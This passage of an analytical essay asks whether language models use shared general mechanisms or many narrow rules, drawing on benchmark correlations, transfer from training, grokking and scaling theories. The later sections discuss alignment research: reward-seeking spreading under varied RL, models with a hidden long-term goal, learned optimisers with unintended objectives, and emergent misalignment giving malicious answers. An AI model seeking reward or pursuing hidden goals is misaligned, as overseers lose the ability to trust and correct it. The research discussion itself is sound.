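Reasoning models complicate the question because they write out intermediate steps before answering. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Over a long solution, the model can therefore carry out a procedure that no single pass contains.

Long addition is a simple example. To add 478 and 356, a model can write 4 and carry 1 (8 + 6 = 14), write 3 and carry 1 (7 + 5 + 1 = 13), and then write 8 (4 + 3 + 1), which gives 834. Each step needs only two digits and a carry, so a table of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries covers every step. With a rule for moving one column to the left, the table can add numbers of any length that fit in the model's input. Someone who examined a single pass would find a lookup table, but the full written solution, produced over many passes, follows a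 general algorithm.

Unreliable rules of thumb can produce reliable results when checking is easy. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 200-step solution is entirely correct only 13% of the time. If the model checks every step, and finds and corrects 95% of its errors, the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.05% per step, and the whole solution is correct about 90% of the time. An exact external check helps even more. If a system finds a valid proof in only one attempt in a thousand, and a program can recognise valid proofs, the system has a 99% chance of finding one in 5,000 independent attempts.

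Written steps help less when the model has misread the problem. In one question, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked for the current cost of some school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview reduced every price by 10%, added the results correctly and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Reasoning can also make some disturbances to the text more harmful. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points in its thinking mode, more than in its standard mode, although the samples contained only 100 questions.

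A model's earlier steps can also distract it. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse than when given that problem alone. While three of these models worked on the last problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems.

### What the record in mathematics refutes

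The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, when the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

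The proof is stronger evidence than the benchmark result, because benchmark problems may resemble problems in the training data, while an open problem has no known solution to retrieve. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to achieve a "novel" goal, and proving an open conjecture seems as clear an example as any. Their suggestion that language models can only replicate reasoning steps from their training data may have been true of the models they tested in 2024, but it no longer holds, unless "replicate" includes combining known steps into new proofs.

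*GSM-Symbolic* suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning. The claim was partly about training on similar examples, since training Phi-3.5 on problems with one extra clause had made it worse at problems with two. As a broader prediction, it has turned out to be wrong. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, training a small Qwen model on step-by-step solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy at predicting program behaviour from 12% to 38%.

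The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a broader forecast, quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Models' record in mathematics counts against the spirit of this forecast but does not strictly refute it, because leading models now also learn from images and from rewards for correct answers, and mathematics is only one part of human intelligence.

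None of this settles what happens inside a single pass. Sutskever's compact representations could produce a new proof, but so could the large collection of rules Sodium describes, if the model combined them over thousands of steps and discarded failed attempts. The record also doesn't show whether the parts a model uses to prove theorems do the same job when it judges an argument about medicine or law. No program can reject bad answers in those fields as reliably as a proof checker rejects bad proofs, so a heuristic that rarely spoils a finished proof might still lead to bad advice.

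## What correlated test scores say about shared causes

A language model that scores higher than others on mathematics tests usually also scores higher on tests of history, law and programming. This looks like evidence that one mechanism serves all these subjects. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what the same pattern means in people.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests, from school arithmetic to clinical knowledge. Every test correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single number can therefore summarise much of a model's performance. One such number is the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models.

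Other researchers have found a similar pattern in different samples. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers major releases from several companies, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, late 2025) has the most varied set of tests.

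| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because Ilić and Gignac used a different statistical model from the others and Epoch AI estimated missing scores. In people, the common factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores.

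### Spearman's general ability and Thomson's bonds

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that all mental tests draw on one general ability, g. On this view, a person's score on a test is λg plus something specific to that test, where λ is how heavily the test depends on g. If g and the scores all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is λ₁λ₂.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains N small independent abilities, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them. One test uses a fraction p of the bonds and another uses a fraction q. A person's score is the total strength of the bonds that the test uses, and the strength of each bond varies between people with variance σ². Then

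variance of the first test = pNσ²

variance of the second test = qNσ²

Only bonds that both tests use contribute to the covariance. A fraction pq of all the bonds should fall into both samples, so the expected covariance is pqNσ², and

correlation ≈ pqNσ² / √(pNσ² × qNσ²) = √(pq)

With 1,000 bonds and p = q = 0.4, each test uses 400 bonds and the two share about 160. Their correlation is 160/400, or 0.4, although the model contains no general ability. If twelve tests all correlated at 0.4, their first principal component would explain 45% of the variance, about the same share that psychologists find in people.

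Thomson's formula has the same form as Spearman's, with λ₁ = √p and λ₂ = √q, so a table of correlations cannot show which was right. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of the two models, concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable even though they imply very different things about the brain. *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) describes a more recent theory, process overlap, which, like Thomson's, explains the correlations without a general ability.

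Thomson's bonds resemble a bag of heuristics whose rules serve many tasks. In such a model, tasks share parts, but no single procedure handles any task on its own. A strong common factor is therefore compatible with narrow rules.

### Correlation between tests that share nothing

Thomson's formula does not fit language models as it stands. To produce an average correlation of 0.73, each test would have to use about 73% of all the bonds, so arithmetic and European history would depend on mostly the same abilities. More likely, the bonds are not independent, because a developer who trains a larger model on more and better data improves almost every ability at once.

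Even a slight tendency of this kind can make two tests correlate strongly. Suppose two tests use 400 bonds each and have none in common, but the strengths of any two bonds correlate at 0.01 across models. If σ² is 1, the variance of each test is 400 + 400 × 399 × 0.01 = 1,996, and the covariance is 400 × 400 × 0.01 = 1,600. The tests then correlate at 1,600/1,996, or about 0.80.

The same reasoning applies to an old objection to Thomson. In *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, Willerman and Bailey (1987) argued that overlapping bonds probably don't explain the correlations, because some correlated abilities seem to be anatomically or functionally independent. If so, something outside the abilities must make them vary together. For models, the obvious candidates are size, data and training effort.

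There is good evidence that these matter. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. In Zhu's sample, release date accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicted, that factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. A similar correction reduced Krakauer's 90% to 77%.

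Much of the common factor remains after these corrections, but it need not come from a shared mechanism. Two models released in the same month can still differ in data quality and in how much their developers spent on later training. Many models also learned from overlapping text, and developers aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The corrections could also remove too much, since better shared mechanisms may be part of the reason newer models are better.

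The individual correlations also follow subject matter less closely than we would expect if shared computations produced them. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, correlated at 0.75 with scores on health questions but at only 0.62 with scores on another set of elementary mathematics questions. That second mathematics set had only 41 questions, which makes its scores noisier, but the correlation with health is still higher after correcting both figures for noise, at 0.77 compared with 0.67.

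Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. These models were good at tasks such as operating a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which suggests that work on one ability had not automatically improved the others. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data also suggest a contingent world, although developers might spend this money even if training generalised well.

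Tasks can also share a mechanism that doesn't contribute to a common factor. If every model had an equally good addition circuit and used it for sums, dates and invoices, the circuit would not make some models better than others, so it would add nothing to the correlations.

### Training on mathematics and testing on something else

Researchers can avoid comparing different models by training one model on a single subject and measuring what happens to its other abilities. They mostly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. A common version compares several attempts at the same problem:

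advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, each of those two has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other six has an advantage of about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base in both ways on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

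| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both made the model better at science and planning, but supervised fine-tuning made it worse at programming and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 publicly available models, and concluded that reinforcement learning generalises better.

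Later work suggests that the training data explain much of this difference. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that reinforcement learning typically uses eight attempts per problem, while supervised fine-tuning uses one solution. When they gave supervised fine-tuning as many attempts, including wrong ones, it generalised to tasks outside mathematics about as well as reinforcement learning did. It did even better with a mixture of solutions, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that supervised fine-tuning could replace reinforcement learning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance in other subjects can fall and then recover during supervised fine-tuning, so researchers who stop early may miss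 the transfer. They also found that safety got worse as reasoning improved.

The effect of mathematics training on other tasks also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Huan and colleagues' problems to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model with reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

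In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four subjects by training Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The logic problems were about people who always tell the truth or always lie. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
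| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training did little for logic. If both subjects depended on one general reasoning mechanism and training improved it, training on either subject should help with the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, so almost any practice at reasoning could bring out its mathematical ability. The model probably still had to learn most of what the logic problems required.

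Some of the gains may come from giving usable answers more often rather than from better reasoning. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. The model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Hou and colleagues found a more extreme case of the same problem on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. Their base model scored 9.2%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to 45.7%, while one version of supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.1%, far below guessing.

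*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model to find counterexamples with reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K score from 83% to 88%, while supervised fine-tuning alone brought no improvement. The base model already formatted its answers correctly, so this is better evidence that reasoning transferred, although the gain was small and both tasks were mathematical.

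### Shared skills or shared habits?

Real transfer can also come from a change in how a model approaches problems. Similarly, a person who learns to check their sums may start checking their essays too, even though writing essays doesn't require arithmetic.

Huan and colleagues found signs of such habits by comparing the tokens each trained model chose with those the original model would have preferred. Reinforcement learning mainly affected a few words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning changed far more. When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model repeatedly wrote "Wait" and considered alternatives, a habit that had transferred from mathematics and didn't help with the email.

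Cheng and colleagues compared the whole strategies that the Qwen model used before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions both times. In equally large samples of answers, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to that question, though a larger sample from the original model might have included it.

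Like Qu and Gomes's account of word problems, their explanation separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 90% of the time when it works step by step and 30% of the time when it guesses a pattern. If it works step by step on 40% of its attempts, it succeeds 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. If mathematics training raises the 40% to 80%, its success rate rises to 78%, although neither method works any better than before. The same change would lower its score on a task where guessing the pattern works better. This could explain why the same training helps some tasks and harms others.

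Two other experiments fit this account. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models trained to pick the best of several mathematics solutions also became better at picking the best program, but training on programs hardly helped with mathematics. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a small model answered questions about code or science and learned from a stronger model's feedback. It generally improved at mathematics too, and the choice of stronger model mattered more than the subject of the questions.

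A habit of checking may depend on a shared mechanism, such as a few attention heads that make the model recheck its last step. But that mechanism could be a small part of what solves the problem, and the steps it triggers could use different parts of the model in each subject. This would be consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that unrelated tasks share few of their most important neurons.

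Researchers could test how much of the transfer comes from the choice of strategy by having the original model finish programming solutions from the trained model's opening lines. If the original model then achieves most of the trained model's gain, mathematics training has mainly changed which strategy the model chooses. If it still fails, the training has probably improved how the model carries out the strategy.

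## Why training produces shared machinery or narrow rules

Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers, months and clock times with the same neurons. A language model's training objective doesn't require this reuse, so something about training must encourage it. The usual explanation is that a network has a limited number of parameters, and training tends to find solutions that use fewer of them. Related tasks often need a common step, so the network should learn that step once and use it for every task.

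### When sharing costs less

Suppose that m tasks need the same step. If each task has its own version, at a cost of c parameters, the total is mc. A shared version costs s parameters, plus an adapter of a parameters per task to convert the inputs and the result. Sharing is cheaper when

s + ma < mc, which means m > s/(c − a)

as long as a is smaller than c. The table uses invented costs of 1,000 parameters for a separate version, 3,000 for a shared one that handles more cases, and 400 for an adapter. The break-even point is 3,000/600, or five tasks.

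| Number of tasks | Separate versions | Shared version with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 11,000 |

With adapters of 900 parameters, the break-even point would rise to 30 tasks, and with adapters of 1,000, sharing would never save parameters. By this argument, training should produce shared machinery only for steps that many tasks need and can connect to through small adapters. Calendar questions are a good candidate. A table for adding 1 to 12 months to any month needs 144 entries, whereas a model that can already add needs only 12 entries to turn months into numbers and 23 to turn the sums from 2 to 24 back into months.

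Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. If limited capacity caused sharing, the smaller model should have shared more. Perhaps it never learned enough French or Chinese to have much to share, but even then, a shortage of parameters would not easily explain the result.

The last premise is weaker still, because gradient descent changes every weight slightly at each step to reduce the error on the current examples, rather than comparing finished designs and choosing the one with the fewest parts. Many training runs add weight decay, but this penalises the sum of the squared weights, not their number. One weight of 2 incurs a penalty of 4, while two weights of 1 that receive the same signal have the same combined effect and incur a penalty of only 2, so weight decay can favour duplicates.

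The order of learning also matters, because once a narrow rule handles a task well, little error remains to push the network towards a shared mechanism. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the pressure to raise the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer, so it is 50 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

A better argument for sharing is that a part that serves 20 tasks receives corrections from all of them, so it can improve faster than a part that serves one, provided the corrections mostly agree. Once the part works, the network has to learn only the adapter for a new task. This would explain why the larger network that Quirke and colleagues trained learned to subtract using the addition circuit they had inserted.

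### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Weight decay can still favour a general solution over memorisation. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Long after its training accuracy has reached 100%, it becomes accurate on new examples as well. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered showed this pattern. Grokking shows that gradient descent can favour a more economical solution within a task, but not that it favours sharing mechanisms across tasks.

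Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce its prediction error by giving those answers higher scores, which raises their predicted probabilities. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which increase the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). If a memorising circuit and a general circuit both fit the training data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

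The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store each new answer. The general circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing one answer takes separate weights with a norm of 1, so storing D answers takes a norm of √D. If a general circuit with a norm of 30 gives equally confident answers, memorising needs a smaller norm for 400 examples (20) and a larger one for 2,500 (50). The two norms are equal at 900 examples, the critical dataset size.

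Efficiency explains why the network switches to the general circuit, but the switch comes late only if that circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training adjusted only how strongly the network used each. The simulation reproduced grokking when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made the general table less efficient, performance on new examples never improved, and when they made both tables equally fast to learn, performance improved without a delay.

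The theory also predicted two effects that the researchers believe nobody had reported before. A network that has grokked should return to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, even if they all come from its original training set. Near the critical size, a network should end up with a mixture of both circuits. The researchers observed both effects. In one case of a mixture, accuracy on new examples rose late and reached only 83%. These results are better evidence for the theory than a fit to known grokking curves, because several rival theories could also fit those curves.

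The implications for language models are less clear, because they see much of their training text only once or a few times and so cannot begin by memorising all of it. Sudden improvements can still occur. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks trained in a single pass over their data. They did badly on both old and new examples while useful internal features slowly formed, then abruptly mastered the task. Pythia's arithmetic heuristics built up gradually, following neither pattern.

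A bag of heuristics also falls between the two kinds of circuit in the theory. A rule such as "the result ends in 8" covers thousands of sums, so the weights the bag needs grow far more slowly with new examples than the weights needed to store answers. The critical amount of data at which a general procedure becomes more efficient could therefore be very large. It might not exist for numbers below 1,000, since even a complete dataset may be too small when there are few possible inputs, as Varma and colleagues note.

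### Thousands of small jumps and one smooth curve

As developers make language models larger and train them on more data, the average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a large number of separate skills could produce this curve, so the curve alone doesn't show that one general ability is steadily improving.

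They suppose that a network learns indivisible units of skill or knowledge, called quanta, and that it either has a quantum or lacks it. It learns the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the k-th quantum follows a power law:

pₖ ∝ k^−(α + 1)

If lacking the necessary quantum always adds the same amount to the error, then the average error after learning the first n quanta is

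Lₙ ≈ L∞ + A × n^−α

where L∞ is the error that would remain with every quantum and A is a constant. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, so the error also falls as a power of size.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 artificial subtasks. Each input consisted of a subtask label and 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether three particular bits, different for each subtask, contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some subtasks were much more common than others. The network learned each one abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, yet its average error fell smoothly.

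A smooth curve is therefore compatible with a bag of heuristics but is not evidence for one, because a quantum can be a fact, a narrow rule or a complete algorithm. A network should learn a step that many tasks share before it learns narrow rules, since the shared step is needed often. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites some support for this order from copies of language models saved during training, which mastered component tasks before the tasks that combine them. But the models may have learned the component tasks first simply because they are easier.

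There could be a very large number of narrow rules. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for six Pythia models of increasing size (a seventh, larger model did not fit the curve). Taken literally, this means a model would need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve the part of its error that can still be removed. After learning the first million quanta, it would still lack the one needed for about 30% of its predictions.

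Real language fits this account less neatly. For most tokens, the error fell at several model sizes rather than in a single jump, which suggests that several quanta contribute to one prediction, much as many heuristics combine to answer 226 − 68. The account also leaves out the replacement that happens in grokking, because it treats quanta as fixed items that a network adds one after another.

Other theories derive power laws in different ways. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives one from the distribution of the barriers that a network has to cross to learn something new, without assuming that skill frequencies follow a power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) examines a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of training steps, and the error falls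 as the number of steps to the power −α. In the basic quanta model, rarer skills take longer to learn, and the exponent is −α/(α + 1). The researchers think the domino exponent agrees better with published results, though they do not claim that their model fully describes scaling. Because different theories predict the same kind of curve, researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it has learned.

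### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that better performance implies better internal organisation. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained by gradient descent on a fixed objective tend to split one concept into disconnected pieces used in different contexts (fracture) and to mix up behaviours that should be independent (entanglement). Kumar and colleagues compare the result to spaghetti code, full of special cases and copied passages.

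Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, and plotting any neuron's activation across all pixels shows what that neuron does. Researchers can therefore see all of the network's behaviour, which is impossible for a language model.

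One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Evolution added neurons and connections as well as changing weights, so later networks could build on patterns already present in earlier ones. For example, a neuron that computes a bell curve of the horizontal position gives the same value at mirrored points on the left and right of the picture, so any neuron that depends only on it will also be symmetrical.

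Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network to a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They also used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the trained networks were disorganised inside. The evolved network came close to having a single, separate function for each important feature of the picture. When they varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at changing one underlying concept while preserving the rest.

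This proves that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal organisation, but it is weak evidence about language models. Kumar and colleagues describe the pictures as a toy domain, do not argue that Picbreeder's method is better in general, and deny that gradient descent must always produce fracture. The comparison also changes several things at once. The evolved network reached the skull through a series of earlier pictures that people had chosen, whereas the other networks were trained towards the finished skull from the start. Each network draws only one picture, so it gains nothing from a mechanism shared across tasks.

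Kumar and colleagues give addition as an example of a concept that a network might split into pieces, and it is one of the few concepts for which researchers have looked for such pieces in a language model. Llama uses the same 28 neurons for sums and calendar questions, which is evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis. But the model could still answer some of the questions without those neurons, so there may be partial duplicates elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues also expected fracture to make models clumsy at the edge of human knowledge. The recent record of AI models is evidence against that, at least in mathematics.

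Entanglement can make overlap scores overstate how much machinery two tasks share. Two tasks may use the same neuron because it performs the same function in both, or because training happened to give it two unrelated functions. Both cases raise the Jaccard overlap, but only the first is a shared mechanism.

### What more varied training changes

In the grokking experiments, each example was a different problem that the network saw many times, so more data also meant more varied data. Only the number of different problems counts towards the critical size, because repeating old ones gives a memorising circuit nothing new to store.

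Varied training data also seems to matter for larger networks, though the evidence is less clear. The Manhattan network trained on random walks handled detours best, but it also had more data. BERT relied less on word overlap after researchers added training examples in which overlap gave the wrong answer. In both cases, the varied data made a narrow rule less accurate. Because a rule that fails in training leaves errors for gradient descent to correct, this adds a second pressure to the one from efficiency.

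The same question applies to the strategies models learn through reinforcement learning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

An earlier toy model, in the post *Physics of RL*, makes the reasoning easy to follow. In each environment, the model being trained either thinks about how to get a high reward or relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

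R = px + (1 − p)y

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, x is the average reward when it seeks reward and y is the average reward when it does not. If p is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of an underlying tendency, gradient ascent changes that tendency in proportion to

p(1 − p)(x − y)

Reward-seeking therefore grows if it earns more than the local skills do, but very slowly while it is rare, and not at all if the model never tries it. With an advantage of 0.2, this expression is about 0.002 when p is 0.01 and 0.05 when p is 0.5.

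The expression p(1 − p)(x − y) is also the covariance between a trait and the reward, which the Price equation from evolutionary biology uses to predict how common a trait will become. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to a simple policy stored as a table. The reward depended on the quality of an action, and each action also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, so a trait can spread without contributing to success.

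In *Physics of RL*, x and y also improve with practice, and practice in one environment can transfer to others. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. With one environment, its local skill can receive all of them. With 1,000 environments, each local skill receives only 10, but a strategy that transfers perfectly still benefits from all 10,000. Spreading the same training over more environments therefore gives each local skill less practice relative to the general strategy.

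The post lets training continue until the strategies stop changing. It defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers well while local skills hardly transfer, critical diversity rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls. The relationship is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with environments that differed from one another gave a similar pattern.

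The result depends on strong assumptions, which the post acknowledges. It assumes, for example, that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help the model when it does think about reward. In practice, both approaches would probably use many of the same skills. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic generalises across environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour useful general skills for the same reason it may favour an unwanted general motive.

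Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that a single goal may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more circumstances. A model that sought reward only as a means to some hidden long-term goal would need an extra step to check when to stop seeking reward, and that step might degrade if it were never used in training. This version of the economy argument has the same weakness, that gradient descent does not remove a part merely because it is unnecessary. Weight decay would gradually shrink the step's weights if they served no other purpose, but it could not remove the step so easily if other computations also used those weights.

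Transfer between environments requires some shared machinery. If each environment used entirely separate parts of the network, an update in one would change nothing in the others, and training on varied environments would give reward-seeking no advantage. Varied reinforcement learning may therefore favour general strategies more when the model starts with more shared machinery. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring transfer in small models by training on one environment at a time, then checking whether reward-seeking carries over to the remaining environments better than local skills do. Researchers could repeat the test on models that share more or fewer neurons between those environments to see whether greater overlap leads to greater transfer.

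## Are a model's goals and character traits held in one place?

Knowing whether tasks share parts of a model doesn't settle whether the model has one goal or many. The neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add both numbers and months would be equally useful for honest accounting and for fraud. A model could similarly have one general planner that works for dozens of unrelated motives, each active in its own kind of situation. Or it could have separate skills for law, code and conversation but choose among their results by a single standard, such as what will please whoever judges them. Two tasks may also have few important neurons in common while a single direction in the residual stream affects the model's conduct in both.

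A goal here means an outcome that a model's actions still tend towards when its circumstances or beliefs change. A character trait, such as honesty or sarcasm, is a consistent way of behaving that doesn't have to aim at any outcome. Most experiments so far concern traits.

### Changing the target of a search

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could produce a learned optimiser, a network that searches through possible plans and ranks them by an explicit internal objective. The training score depends only on the network's behaviour, so the network could score well even if its objective differed from the one its developers intended.

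If a model's goals are held in one place, researchers might be able to correct them directly. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposes finding the model's search process and its internal concept of what people want from it, then rewiring the search to aim at that concept. The plan assumes that the model has such a concept and that its search can work towards different targets. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail and that someone would still have to choose the right target.

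Rohin Shah objected in the comments that search takes a lot of computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is coming up with good candidates, and changing the search's target would not change how the network comes up with them.

Much of their argument concerned A\*, a standard search algorithm for finding a route. At each step, A\* examines the location x with the lowest value of

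f(x) = g(x) + h(x)

where g(x) is the cost of reaching x and h(x) is an estimate of the remaining cost. Shah expects training to produce estimates that suit only the goal the network was trained on. Suppose a search starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from each end, and its stored estimates give the distance to the right-hand end. Someone changes the target to the left-hand end but leaves the estimates alone. Every location to the right has f = 10, while the first one to the left has f = 1 + 11 = 12, so the search examines the whole right-hand side before it takes a step to the left. If it has time for only 11 locations, including the start, it never looks in the new direction.

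Wentworth replied that a program can generate useful estimates for any target by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance, which works as an estimate wherever the target is. He also expects a capable model to call its search repeatedly on smaller problems, so researchers would need to change only the outermost target. Shah agreed that a network could be built this way, but still expects search to play a smaller part than specialised knowledge. The chess network Leela is some evidence for his view, because it looks ahead but its later layers can override the result in favour of safer play. Changing the target of the look-ahead would not remove that preference.

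Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory starts from reinforcement instead of search. When an action earns a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it in that situation. The result, on this account, is a collection of motives, or shards, each of which is active in situations like those that strengthened it. A simple way to write this is

score(a) = w₁(x)v₁(a) + w₂(x)v₂(a) + …

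where wᵢ(x) is how strongly situation x activates motive i, and vᵢ(a) is how much that motive favours action a. A model with a single goal is the special case in which one motive dominates in every situation. With enough motives and freely chosen weights, the formula could fit any behaviour at all, so the theory is informative only if researchers can identify the motives or predict when one will give way to another.

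### From bad advice to a toxic persona

The main evidence that a model's traits are held in one place comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

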